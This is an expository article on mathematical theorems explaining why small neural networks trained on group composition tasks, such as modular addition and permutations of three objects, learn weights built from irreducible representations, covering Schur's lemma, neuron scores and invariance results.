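# Theorems on why neural networks learn irreducible group representations

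## Groups, representations and the networks the theorems describe

Among the simplest structured tasks a neural network can learn is to take two elements of a finite group and output the element they combine to make. The group might be the integers modulo some number under addition, or the permutations of a few objects. Small networks that master the task tend to have weights that are combinations of the group's irreducible representations, which are, roughly, the smallest systems of matrices that multiply the way the group's elements compose. For modular addition, these are sines and cosines. Since 2023, several teams have proved theorems that derive this form of the weights from general premises instead of inspecting trained networks.

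*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which preceded the theorems, analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, that had learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those quickly but began to get the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking. The trained network converted each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa) at five of the 56 available frequencies w = 2πk/113, those with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its later layers used the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum to combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The output score for a candidate answer c was then close to a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a+b−c)), each of which peaks at c = a+b. The five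 cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores, and for 433 of the 512 hidden neurons a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Deleting any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

The network uses five frequencies rather than one because, with a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. It needs several waves that agree only at the right answer. The number varies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives three to eight frequencies for transformers of this kind. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extended the analysis to other groups, including permutations, where irreducible representations take the place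 of sines and cosines. Researchers have since disputed how trained networks use these representations, but the theorems are meant to explain why the representations appear in the weights.

### Groups and their representations

A group is a set G with a rule that combines any two elements a and b into an element ab of G. The rule is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). G has an identity element e, which satisfies ae = ea = a for every a, and each element a has an inverse a⁻¹, which satisfies aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. The number of elements in G is written |G|.

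Two groups serve as examples throughout. Z5 consists of the integers 0 to 4 with addition modulo 5, so that 3 + 4 = 2. It is abelian, meaning that the order in which two elements are combined doesn't change the result. S3 consists of the six permutations of three objects. In the usual notation, (12) swaps objects 1 and 2, and (123) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. S3 is not abelian, because doing (123) first and (12) second gives (23), whereas the opposite order gives (13).

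A representation ρ assigns an invertible matrix to each group element so that composing elements corresponds to multiplying matrices: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). The size of the matrices is its dimension. For Z5 one can use 1 × 1 matrices, that is, complex numbers, and set

ρₖ(a) = e^(2πika/5), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

The number k is the frequency. At k = 1, each step of the group turns the complex plane by 72 degrees. The elements 3 and 4 become turns of 216 and 288 degrees. Together they make a turn of 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees, the turn for 2.

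A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if the only subspaces that all its matrices map into themselves are zero and the whole space. Every one-dimensional representation is irreducible. Abelian groups have no other irreps over the complex numbers, and the five ρₖ are the complete list for Z5. Non-abelian groups always have irreps of higher dimension too. Two representations that differ only by a change of basis count as the same. For a finite group, some basis always makes the matrices unitary, meaning that they preserve lengths.

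S3 has three irreps. The trivial one sends every permutation to 1. The sign representation sends the identity and the two three-cycles to +1 and the three swaps to −1. The third is two-dimensional. To construct it, the textbook *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) places the objects 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at 120, 240 and 0 degrees on a circle. Each permutation of the corners is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, so it can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix.

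| Element | Motion of the triangle | Trivial | Sign | Two-dimensional irrep | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | none | 1 | 1 | [1, 0; 0, 1] | 2 |
| (123) | rotation by 120° | 1 | 1 | [−1/2, −√3/2; √3/2, −1/2] | −1 |
| (132) | rotation by 240° | 1 | 1 | [−1/2, √3/2; −√3/2, −1/2] | −1 |
| (12) | reflection, corner 3 fixed | 1 | −1 | [1, 0; 0, −1] | 0 |
| (23) | reflection, corner 1 fixed | 1 | −1 | [−1/2, −√3/2; −√3/2, 1/2] | 0 |
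| (13) | reflection, corner 2 fixed | 1 | −1 | [−1/2, √3/2; √3/2, 1/2] | 0 |

The matrix of (12) times the matrix of (123) is the matrix of (23), matching the product (12)(123) = (23) in the group. The representation is irreducible because the six matrices preserve no common line. The matrix of (12) preserves only the horizontal and vertical axes, and a rotation by 120 degrees moves both.

The last column holds the character of the two-dimensional irrep. A representation's character, written χ(g), is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for g. It does not depend on the basis, and it takes the same value on g and on hgh⁻¹ for every h. The elements hgh⁻¹, for all h in the group, form the conjugacy class of g. The three swaps form one conjugacy class, so they share the value 0, and the two three-cycles form another, so they share −1. A group has as many irreps over the complex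 numbers as it has conjugacy classes.

### The regular representation and the Fourier transform

Every group G has a regular representation, which acts on a vector space with one coordinate per group element. Each g in G moves the entry at position h to position gh, so its matrix is a |G| × |G| permutation matrix. For Z5, the matrix of 1 shifts a list of five numbers by one place. This representation matters for neural networks because a neuron with one input weight per group element has a weight vector in this space.

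According to the textbook *Representation Theory of Finite Groups* (2010), the regular representation contains each irrep as many times as its dimension, so the squared dimensions of the irreps add up to |G|. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 for Z5 and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for S3. The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of positions it leaves fixed, so the regular representation of S3 has trace 6 at the identity and 0 elsewhere. The characters of the irreps, with the two-dimensional one counted twice, add up to the same values: 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 at the identity, 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 at a swap and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 at a three-cycle.

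The change of basis that splits the regular representation into irreps is the group Fourier transform. It takes a function u on the group and returns one matrix coefficient per irrep. In the normalization that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, use, the coefficient at ρ and the formula that recovers u are

û[ρ] = (1/|G|) Σ_g u(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

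u(g) = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(û[ρ] ρ(g)),

where d_ρ is the dimension of ρ and tr is the trace. Other papers leave out the factor 1/|G| in the first line and put it in the second. On Z5 the transform is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, with five complex numbers as output. On S3 it turns six numbers into two numbers and one 2 × 2 matrix, so nothing is lost.

The function that is 1 at the identity of S3 and 0 elsewhere has coefficients 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 times the identity matrix, so it contains every irrep. The recovery formula writes it as a sum of characters, (1/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ χ_ρ(g). Putting g = abc⁻¹ turns this into the function that is 1 when c = ab and 0 otherwise, the perfect answer to the composition task. Characters are therefore a natural output for a network. The two-dimensional irrep of S3 is enough by itself, because χ(abc⁻¹) is 2 at the right answer and 0 or −1 at the five wrong ones.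 The sign representation gives two wrong answers the same score as the right one, so it can't solve the task alone. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks whose output scores were proportional to such characters, according to the summary in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023).

A neuron "uses one irrep" if the Fourier coefficients of its weight vectors are zero at every other irrep (or, for reasons that follow, at all but one of the others). How much this restricts a neuron depends on the group. On S3, a weight vector confined to the two-dimensional irrep can be any combination of the irrep's four matrix entries, so it ranges over four of six dimensions. For addition modulo 113, a weight vector restricted in this way ranges over only two of 113 dimensions.

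### Why real weights need pairs of frequencies

Network weights are real numbers, and the irreps of Z5 other than the trivial one take complex values. The two fit together because the coefficients of a real function come in conjugate pairs: û at frequency 5 − k is the complex conjugate of û at frequency k. A real weight vector that contains frequency 1 must contain frequency 4 in equal strength. If the coefficient at frequency 1 is re^(iφ), the two terms add up to

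re^(iφ) e^(2πia/5) + re^(−iφ) e^(−2πia/5) = 2r cos(2πa/5 + φ).

The result is one real cosine. The coefficient's size determines its amplitude, and the coefficient's angle determines its phase φ. With r = 1/2 and φ = 0, the five weights are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With φ = 90 degrees, they are 0, −0.95, −0.59, 0.59 and 0.95. Papers on modular addition usually count each conjugate pair as a single frequency, so the modulus 113 has 56 frequencies rather than 112. When the modulus n is even, the frequency n/2 is its own conjugate. It alternates between +1 and −1, and its phase only determines the sign.

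One can also define irreps over the real numbers. Frequencies 1 and 4 then merge into a two-dimensional irrep, in which a acts as a rotation of the plane by 72a degrees. For nonzero a, this rotation maps no real line through the origin to itself, so the irrep doesn't split over the reals, though over the complex numbers it splits into two one-dimensional irreps. The rule about squared dimensions fails over the reals because Z5 has real irreps of dimensions 1, 2 and 2, whose squares add up to 9 rather than 5.

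S3 avoids this complication because all the matrices in the table above are real. Whether an irrep's matrices are real can depend on the basis. He and colleagues write the same two-dimensional irrep with complex entries, so that (123) becomes a diagonal matrix with e^(2πi/3) and its conjugate on the diagonal. The trace is still −1. For Z5 no change of basis helps, because changing the basis does not change a 1 × 1 matrix. Non-abelian groups can also have irreps that are not real in any basis. He and colleagues study one with 21 elements, which has two three-dimensional irreps that are complex conjugates of each other. The eight-element quaternion group has a two-dimensional irrep whose character is real, but no basis makes all its matrices real. This matters because Morwani and colleagues prove their theorem on general group composition only for groups whose irreps are all real.

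### The two-layer quadratic network

Most of the theorems about group composition concern one small network. Each input is one-hot, meaning that the element a enters as a list of |G| numbers with a 1 at the position of a and zeros elsewhere. A hidden neuron (u, v, w) has a weight u(a) for each possible first input, a weight v(b) for each possible second input and an output weight w(c) for each possible answer. It adds the two input weights, squares the sum and multiplies the result by w. With m neurons and no bias terms, the score of answer c is

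f(a, b)[c] = Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c), with i running from 1 to m.

The network's answer is the c with the highest score. Papers differ in small details, such as whether they average over neurons or give each neuron its own scale factor. The separate vectors u and v let the network distinguish the left factor from the right one, which it must do when the group is non-abelian.

The square is what makes the task possible. It expands into u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b), and only the last term depends on both inputs jointly. To see what a neuron contributes, take the amount by which it raises the correct score above the average score, and sum this over all pairs (a, b). Write w₀ for w minus its mean. The two squared terms drop out, because for fixed a the product ab runs through the whole group as b does, and w₀ sums to zero. What remains is twice

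Σ u(a) v(b) w₀(ab), summed over all a and b.

This is the trilinear score of the neuron. On Z5, if u, v and w are all the cosine cos(2πa/5), the score is 25/4 = 6.25. Shifting the phase of w by φ multiplies the score by cos φ, and giving w frequency 2 while u and v keep frequency 1 makes the score zero. A neuron of this kind helps the right answer, on average over the table, only to the extent that its three weight vectors share a frequency and their phases fit together.

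Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights with which this network adds modulo p. Every neuron has cosine weights at one frequency, with random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum. Multiplying out the square and the output cosine produces a term ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), in which the phases cancel, and several unwanted waves, which keep a random phase and so average out over many neurons. For Z5, with neurons spread evenly over frequencies 1 and 2, the wanted terms sum to 1 at the right answer and to −0.25 at each of the four wrong ones. Gromov also trained such networks and found weights close to this solution, with phases that approximately satisfied the sum rule.

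Cosines can solve the task, but this does not explain why training finds them, because other solutions exist. Morwani and colleagues construct weights for the same network that fit every pair but spread over many frequencies. Something must select among the solutions, and the loss function and the training procedure are the obvious candidates.

This literature uses two loss functions. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the results, then takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. With the scores 1 and −0.25 from the example, the right answer gets probability 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. Multiplying all the scores by ten reduces the loss to about 0.000015. Once every answer is right, larger weights can always reduce cross-entropy further, so a theorem about its minimum has to control the size of the weights.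 Squared loss adds up the squared differences between the scores and a target that is 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere. The target is fixed, so scores that overshoot it also increase the loss. Gromov trained with squared loss; Morwani and colleagues and He and colleagues use cross-entropy.

Most of the theorems assume training on the full multiplication table, all |G|² pairs. This makes the mathematics symmetric, since every pair is treated alike, but it leaves no unseen pairs to generalize to. Such theorems can establish which features a network learns, but cannot by themselves explain the late jump in accuracy on unseen pairs that Nanda and colleagues saw when training on 30% of the table.

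### Three routes to the irreps

The first route uses invariance. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that if the output of a suitable network stays the same whenever a group acts on its input, each unit's weights must form an irrep up to a linear map. The margin route concerns the end of training. Morwani and colleagues show that the networks with the widest gap in score between the right answer and the best wrong one, at a fixed weight norm, consist of neurons that each use a single irrep. The dynamics route concerns the course of training. He and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives each neuron to one irrep and its conjugate, and Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sequential Group Composition* that networks with tiny initial weights learn the irreps one after another.

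The margin and dynamics theorems are about networks with real weights that take two group elements and predict their product. The invariance theorems are about networks that take a single signal with one number per group element, such as brightness values around a ring. The group shifts the signal, and the network should give the same output for every shifted copy. Its weights are complex numbers, or complex matrices when the group is non-abelian.

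## Schur's lemma: what symmetry settles and what it leaves open

The invariance, margin and dynamics theorems all rely on Schur's lemma, which restricts which linear maps can commute with a group. As a result, any calculation that respects the group's symmetry splits into separate calculations, one per irrep. The lemma does not explain why a single neuron would use only one irrep. For the two-layer quadratic network, explaining that also requires a short inequality about cubic functions.

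### The lemma and its proof

Let ρ and σ be irreps of a group G over the complex numbers, and let M be a matrix with Mρ(g) = σ(g)M for every g in G. Schur's lemma has two parts:

1. If ρ and σ are different irreps, and not one irrep in two bases, then M = 0.
2. If σ = ρ, then M is a multiple of the identity matrix.

To prove part 1, suppose that M sends some vector x to zero. Then Mρ(g)x = σ(g)Mx = 0, so M sends ρ(g)x to zero too. The vectors that M sends to zero therefore form a subspace that every ρ(g) maps into itself. Since ρ is irreducible, this subspace is either zero or the whole space. Similarly, the outputs of M form a subspace that every σ(g) maps into itself, because σ(g)Mx = Mρ(g)x is again an output. Since σ is irreducible, this subspace is also either zero or the whole space. If M is nonzero, it is therefore invertible, and σ(g) = Mρ(g)M⁻¹ is ρ in another basis.

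For part 2, let λ be an eigenvalue of M. The matrix M − λI also commutes with every ρ(g) and is not invertible, so it must be zero by the argument for part 1. Therefore M = λI.

We can check Schur's lemma by hand on the two-dimensional irrep of S3. A matrix that commutes with the matrix of (12), [1, 0; 0, −1], must be diagonal. If it also commutes with the rotation by 120 degrees, its two diagonal entries must be equal.

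Part 2 needs complex numbers because a real matrix may have no real eigenvalue. In the real two-dimensional irrep of Z5, every element acts as a rotation, and a 90-degree rotation commutes with them all but is not a multiple of the identity. This extra freedom is the phase of a cosine, since shifting the phase of a wave on Z5 commutes with shifting its position.

### Orthogonality of the matrix entries

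The lemma turns into a statement about sums over the group through averaging. Take any matrix A of the right shape and form

M = (1/|G|) Σ_g σ(g) A ρ(g⁻¹).

Replacing g by hg only reorders the sum, so σ(h)Mρ(h⁻¹) = M for every h, which is the condition in Schur's lemma. By the lemma, M is zero if σ and ρ are different irreps, and a multiple of the identity if σ = ρ. In that case, every term in the average has the same trace as A, so the multiple is tr(A)/d, where d is the dimension of ρ.

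Now let A have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and read off the entries of M one at a time. For unitary matrices, ρ(g⁻¹) is the conjugate transpose of ρ(g), and the result is

(1/|G|) Σ_g ρ_ij(g) ρ_kl(g)* = 1/d if i = k and j = l, and 0 otherwise,

where the star on a number means its complex conjugate. For entries of two different irreps the average is always 0. These are the orthogonality relations. Each matrix entry, viewed as a function on the group, is orthogonal to every other entry, and its mean squared size is 1/d.

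On S3, with the elements in the order e, (123), (132), (12), (23), (13), the top-left entry of the two-dimensional irrep takes the values 1, −1/2, −1/2, 1, −1/2, −1/2. Their squares add up to 3, which is the order of the group divided by the dimension of the irrep, 6/2. The bottom-right entry takes the values 1, −1/2, −1/2, −1, 1/2, 1/2. It is orthogonal to the top-left entry, since the products of their values add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The four matrix entries, the sign representation and the constant function are six mutually orthogonal functions. Since S3 has six elements, they form a basis for all weight vectors.

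The same count works for every group, since the squared dimensions of the irreps add up to |G|. Expanding a function u in this basis gives the recovery formula for the group Fourier transform. It also gives a formula for lengths,

Σ_g u(g)² = |G| Σ_ρ d ‖û[ρ]‖²,

where ‖û[ρ]‖² is the sum of the squared absolute values of the matrix's entries.

### Maps that commute with the group

A group can act on a weight vector in two ways. Left translation by g moves the weight at position x to position gx, and right translation by h moves it to xh. These operations differ when the group is non-abelian. By the definition of the Fourier transform, left translation changes û[ρ] into û[ρ]ρ(g⁻¹), and right translation changes it into ρ(h⁻¹)û[ρ].

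Left translation therefore acts on each of the d rows of û[ρ] separately and in the same way. Let F be a linear map on weight vectors that commutes with every left translation. F splits into pieces that each map one row of a Fourier matrix to one row of the same or another Fourier matrix. Each piece satisfies the condition in Schur's lemma, so pieces between different irreps are zero, and a piece between two rows of the same irrep multiplies the row by a number. If A_ρ is the d × d matrix of these numbers, F sends û[ρ] to A_ρ û[ρ], so F is block-diagonal in the Fourier basis.

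An arbitrary linear map on the six weights of S3 has 36 free parameters. A map that commutes with left translations has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, which are the entries of one matrix A_ρ for each irrep ρ. If the map also commutes with right translations, each A_ρ must commute with every ρ(h), so by part 2 of the lemma it is a multiple of the identity. That leaves three parameters, one per irrep.

### Which subspaces respect the symmetry of the task

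Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) use Schur's lemma in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* to list the subspaces in which a network's input weights could lie if they shared the symmetry of the multiplication table. They describe each subspace by its projector, the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. They prove that a projector commutes with all left and all right translations exactly when it keeps some set of irrep blocks whole and removes the others, with both members of each conjugate pair of complex irreps kept or removed together.

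A projection that commutes with both kinds of translation multiplies each û[ρ] by a number λ_ρ. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so λ_ρ² = λ_ρ, and λ_ρ is 0 or 1. Because the weights are real, λ_ρ is the same for an irrep and its conjugate. Conversely, translations map each block to itself, so a projection that keeps some blocks whole and removes the rest commutes with every translation.

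The projector onto one block has an explicit formula,

P_ρ = (d/|G|) Σ_g χ(g)* R(g),

where R(g) is the matrix of g in the regular representation. For the two-dimensional irrep of S3, the characters 2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 turn this into one third of 2R(e) − R(123) − R(132). In words, the projector subtracts from each weight the mean over the three permutations with the same sign. It removes two of the six dimensions and keeps four. S3 has three blocks, so it has 2³ = 8 projectors of this kind, including the one that keeps everything and the one that keeps nothing.

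The condition has to hold on both sides because the task is symmetric on both sides. Replacing a by ga and b by bh changes the answer from ab to g(ab)h. Replacing a by ak and b by k⁻¹b, for any group element k, leaves the answer unchanged. Together, these replacements translate each input and the answer on both the left and the right.

Symmetry on only one side would allow a continuum of further subspaces. A projector that commutes only with left translations changes û[ρ] into A_ρ û[ρ], where A_ρ can be any d × d projection. On S3, it could keep the first row of the 2 × 2 Fourier matrix and remove the second. The remaining weight vectors are combinations of the two entries in the first column of the irrep's matrices. Corner 3 of the triangle sits at (1, 0), so this column is the point to which a permutation moves that corner. A network with its first-input weights in this subspace could use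 only the position of object 3, so it could not distinguish the identity from (12). A right translation can put another object in the place of object 3, which moves the subspace, so the two-sided condition excludes it.

For S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, the theorem leaves 128 possible projectors, one for each subset of the seven irreps. Jeong and colleagues shorten the list by requiring that the blocks together distinguish every element from the identity, which the trivial and sign irreps cannot do. The smallest remaining subspaces belong to the two four-dimensional irreps. Each has 16 of the 120 dimensions, and symmetry gives no reason to prefer either.

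The theorem also concerns the task, not the training. Random initial weights are not symmetric, so gradient descent need not end in one of these subspaces, and Jeong and colleagues leave that question to their training experiments. A limitation that matters more for the rest of the theory is that the theorem describes a subspace shared by all the neurons. If that subspace contains five blocks, a single neuron can have components in all five.

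### The score of a neuron, one irrep at a time

How much a single quadratic neuron (u, v, w) helps the right answer is measured by its trilinear score. With w centred, this is

T(u, v, w) = Σ u(a) v(b) w(ab), summed over all a and b.

Write U, V and W for the Fourier matrices of u, v and w at an irrep ρ of dimension d. The recovery formula, together with ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b), gives

w(ab) = Σ_ρ d tr(W ρ(a) ρ(b)).

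Because u is real, Σ_a u(a)ρ(a) equals |G|U*, where the star on a matrix means its conjugate transpose, and the same holds for v. Summing over a and b therefore puts |G|U* in the place of ρ(a) and |G|V* in the place of ρ(b). The total is a real number, so it equals its own complex conjugate, which is

T(u, v, w) = |G|² Σ_ρ d tr(W* V U).

The trivial irrep contributes nothing because w is centred. For the cosine neuron on Z5, each of the three coefficients is 1/2 at frequencies 1 and 4, so the formula gives 25 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 6.25, which matches the result of computing the sum directly.

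The orthogonality relations ensure that no term in the formula combines the part of u in one irrep with the part of v or w in another. Symmetry rules out nothing more, so a neuron's score can still include contributions from every irrep at once.

### Why the best neuron uses a single irrep

Multiplying u, v and w by 2 multiplies the score by 8, so there is no best neuron unless the weights are limited. We therefore require each of the three vectors to have length 1.

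Suppose at first that the neuron lies in one block, with an irrep whose matrices are real. By the formula for lengths, U, V and W then each have squared size 1/(|G|d). Two standard inequalities bound the trace:

tr(W* V U) ≤ ‖W‖ ‖VU‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖V‖ ‖U‖.

The trace reaches ‖W‖‖VU‖ only if W is a positive multiple of VU. The norm ‖VU‖ reaches ‖V‖‖U‖ only if both matrices have rank one and share a vector q, so that U = qr* and V = pq*. Then W is proportional to pr*. For example, a neuron can have entry (i, j) of the irrep's matrices as u, entry (j, k) as v and entry (i, k) as w. The product u(a)v(b) is then one of the d terms that sum to entry (i, k) of ρ(a)ρ(b), so the neuron carries out one step of a matrix multiplication.

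Putting the sizes into the formula gives the best score within the block,

|G|² × d × (|G|d)^(−3/2) = √(|G|/d).

The bound falls with dimension as d^(−1/2). For a complex irrep, 2d replaces d because the irrep and its conjugate must share the weights. He et al. derive the same bound for their energy function, but the order d^(−3/2) they give just after it does not follow from it.

Now suppose the neuron spreads over several blocks. Let x_ρ, y_ρ and z_ρ be the lengths of the parts of u, v and w in block ρ, so that Σ x_ρ², Σ y_ρ² and Σ z_ρ² are each at most 1. The score is at most the best single-block value times Σ x_ρ y_ρ z_ρ. That sum is at most the largest x_ρ times Σ y_ρ z_ρ, and Σ y_ρ z_ρ is at most 1. The score can therefore reach the maximum only if some x_ρ equals 1, which puts all of u in one block, and v and w must then lie entirely in that block too.

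Symmetry explains the division into blocks, but a neuron concentrates in one block because the score is cubic and the norm is limited. If a neuron splits its squared length evenly among n equally good blocks, its score is n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n times the single-block score. If the score had two factors instead of three, the same split would give n × 1/n = 1 times the single-block score, and concentration would have no advantage.

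On S3 the numbers are as follows, with the same unit-length vector for u, v and w in each row.

| Weight vector | Score |
|---|---|
| Sign representation | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Top-left entry of the two-dimensional irrep (rank one) | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Equal mixture of the two vectors above | 1.48 |
| Character of the two-dimensional irrep (rank two) | √6/2 ≈ 1.22 |
| 1 at the identity, 0 elsewhere | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

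The character lies entirely in one block but scores less than the single entry, because its Fourier matrix is a multiple of the identity and has rank two. The last row shows a neuron that looks up one entry of the multiplication table, e times e. Its weight vector is spread across every irrep rather than concentrated in one. The difference is larger for addition modulo 113, where the lookup neuron scores 0.99 and a neuron with a single cosine scores √(113/2), about 7.5.

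The equal mixture scores lower than either of its parts. If a neuron moves gradually from the two-dimensional irrep to the sign representation, its score falls from 1.73 to a minimum of 1.41, when a third of the squared length has moved, then rises to 2.45. Small improvements along this path lead to whichever end is on the same side of the minimum, so training that increases the score may not reach the highest peak.

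The sign representation scores highest on S3 but can't solve the task alone, so a network made only of the best-scoring neurons would fail. The margin and dynamics theorems both need further arguments to explain why several irreps appear.

The rank-one conclusion fails for one class of irreps. For the two-dimensional irrep of the quaternion group, the Fourier matrix of a real weight vector is always a multiple of a unitary matrix, so its rank is 0 or 2. The best score for this irrep is √8/2, about 1.41, rather than √(8/2) = 2. The weights still concentrate in one block, but a claim of rank one for every finite group needs an exception for irreps of this type.

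### One score behind four objectives

Several papers arrive at this score, or something close to it, from different losses and questions. Schur's lemma makes this less surprising. Suppose an objective is linear in each of u, v and w and does not change when we relabel the inputs a and b and the answer ab as gak, k⁻¹bh and g(ab)h. The element k acts on the left of U and on the right of V, and by the lemma the only invariant way to pair those two sides is to multiply the matrices at the same irrep. The same holds for g and h. Every such objective is therefore a sum of terms c_ρ tr(W*VU), with one free coefficient c_ρ per irrep.

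With cross-entropy, the score appears at both the start and the end of training. He et al. study the start, when all the outputs are close to zero and the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. To first order, the loss then falls only when the gap between the right answer's output and the average output grows. Their energy function for a neuron is T/|G|². Morwani et al. study the end, through the expected margin, which is the average gap between the right answer's output and those of the wrong answers. If all wrong answers count equally, one neuron contributes 2T/(|G|(|G|−1)). On S3, equal weighting would select only sign neurons. For general groups they instead weight the wrong answers by conjugacy class, which multiplies each irrep's term by a factor proportional to √d. This cancels the d^(−1/2), so all the nontrivial irreps are tied. They also limit the sum of the squared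 lengths of u, v and w rather than each length separately, and the best neuron divides that total equally among the three.

With squared loss, the score measures how well a small neuron matches the part of the target that the rest of the network does not yet produce. Marchetti and colleagues, in *Sequential Group Composition*, call this match the neuron's utility. Their framework, alternating gradient flow, describes training from very small weights as a series of steps in which neurons first maximize utility and then grow. For two one-hot inputs with the mean removed, the initial utility is 2T/|G|², after relabeling each element as its inverse and swapping u and v. Once the network has learned some irreps, their terms vanish from the sum and the other terms do not change. For a sequence of k inputs, the score has k + 1 factors and its maximum falls as d^(−(k−1)/2), so the advantage of small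 irreps grows with the length of the sequence.

The energy function of Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, looks different because it contains no output weights. It is half the squared length of a vector with one entry per answer c. Each entry is the sum of the neuron's activation over all pairs with ab = c, minus the mean. The trilinear score is, up to a factor of 2, the inner product of this vector with w. The best score that any unit-length w can reach for given u and v is therefore proportional to the vector's length, and the energy is proportional to the square of that best score. Tian finds local maxima with heights proportional to 1/d for a real irrep and 1/(2d) for a complex pair, which are the squares of d^(−1/2) and (2d)^(−1/2).

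## Networks that are exactly invariant to a group

The invariance theorem that Marchetti and colleagues prove in *Harmonics of Learning* assumes that the network is exactly invariant to the group and that its architecture meets some conditions. The theorem doesn't depend on the loss function or on how the network is trained.

### The premises

The input is a signal x with one complex number x(g) for each group element g, and the group acts on it by left translation. Each unit has a size d, chosen in advance, and a d × d complex matrix W(g) for every g. It first computes the sum of W(g)x(g) over the group. When d = 1, the unit is an ordinary neuron with complex weights, and we can write the sum as Wx.

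The theorem has four premises besides complex weights:

- **Invariance.** The network computes the same output for x and for every translate of x.
- **Adjunction.** Translating the input by h has the same effect as translating the weights by h⁻¹. This is true of any network that uses the input only through the sums above. It turns invariance into a statement about weights: the translated weights compute the same function as the original ones.
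- **Unitary symmetries.** If two weight settings compute the same function and have the same norm in every unit, they differ only by a unitary matrix on each unit, so that W′(g) = W(g)U for all g. When d = 1, U is a phase, that is, a complex number of absolute value 1.
- **Surjectivity.** The matrices W(g) of a unit span all d × d matrices. For a neuron, this only means that the weights are not all zero. In general it requires d² ≤ |G|.

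The conclusion, Theorem 10 of the paper, is that every unit has the form

W(g) = M ρ(g)*,

where ρ is an irreducible unitary representation and M is a fixed matrix.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which requires the function to determine the weights almost completely. In particular, swapping the weights of two units must change the function.

### The proof

Translating the weights by h changes neither the function nor the norms. By unitary symmetries, there is a unitary matrix ρ(h) with

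W(h⁻¹k) = W(k)ρ(h) for every k in G.

Now translate by the product gh. Applying the rule for h and then the rule for g gives

W(h⁻¹g⁻¹k) = W(g⁻¹k)ρ(h) = W(k)ρ(g)ρ(h).

The left side also equals W(k)ρ(gh), so W(k)(ρ(gh) − ρ(g)ρ(h)) = 0 for every k. Since the W(k) span all matrices, some linear combination of them is the identity. Therefore ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), and ρ is a representation. Setting k = e gives W(h⁻¹) = W(e)ρ(h), which is the stated form with M = W(e).

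Surjectivity also makes ρ irreducible. Suppose every ρ(g) mapped some proper nonzero subspace L into itself. Every W(g) = Mρ(g)* would then send L into the subspace ML, whose dimension is at most that of L. All combinations of the W(g) would do the same, so they could not include every matrix.

Without surjectivity, an invariant unit can contain more than one irrep. For example, on Z3, the integers modulo 3, let d = 2 and let W(g) be the diagonal matrix with entries e^(−2πig/3) and e^(2πig/3). The function W(x)W(x)* is invariant, but the unit contains two irreps. The matrices W(g) span only the diagonal matrices, so surjectivity fails. No choice of weights could fix this, because Z3 has no irrep of dimension 2.

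The spanning argument also works for nonlinear encoders. In *Neural Fourier Transform*, Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues (2023) consider an encoder whose output is multiplied by a matrix M(g) when g acts on the data, and a decoder that recovers the data. If the encoder's outputs span the latent space, M must be a representation. M is usually reducible, so they split it into irreps afterwards.

Corollary 11 of *Harmonics of Learning* obtains the full Fourier transform by also assuming that all the weights together form a unitary matrix up to a factor of √|G|. Two units with the same irrep would use the same functions on the group and could not be orthogonal, so each irrep appears exactly once. The premises imply that each leftover matrix M is unitary. The paper instead states that M has Frobenius norm 1, which is right only for d = 1. For example, the Fourier transform itself satisfies the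 premises with M equal to the identity, and the 2 × 2 identity has norm √2.

### A neuron on the integers modulo 3

Consider a neuron on Z3 with weights (w₀, w₁, w₂) and output |Wx|². If it is invariant, a shift by one place multiplies its weights by a phase z:

(w₂, w₀, w₁) = z(w₀, w₁, w₂).

Going once around the ring gives w₀ = z³w₀, so z is a cube root of 1. The weights are therefore a multiple of one of the three irreps, (1, 1, 1), (1, ω*, ω) or (1, ω, ω*), where ω = e^(2πi/3).

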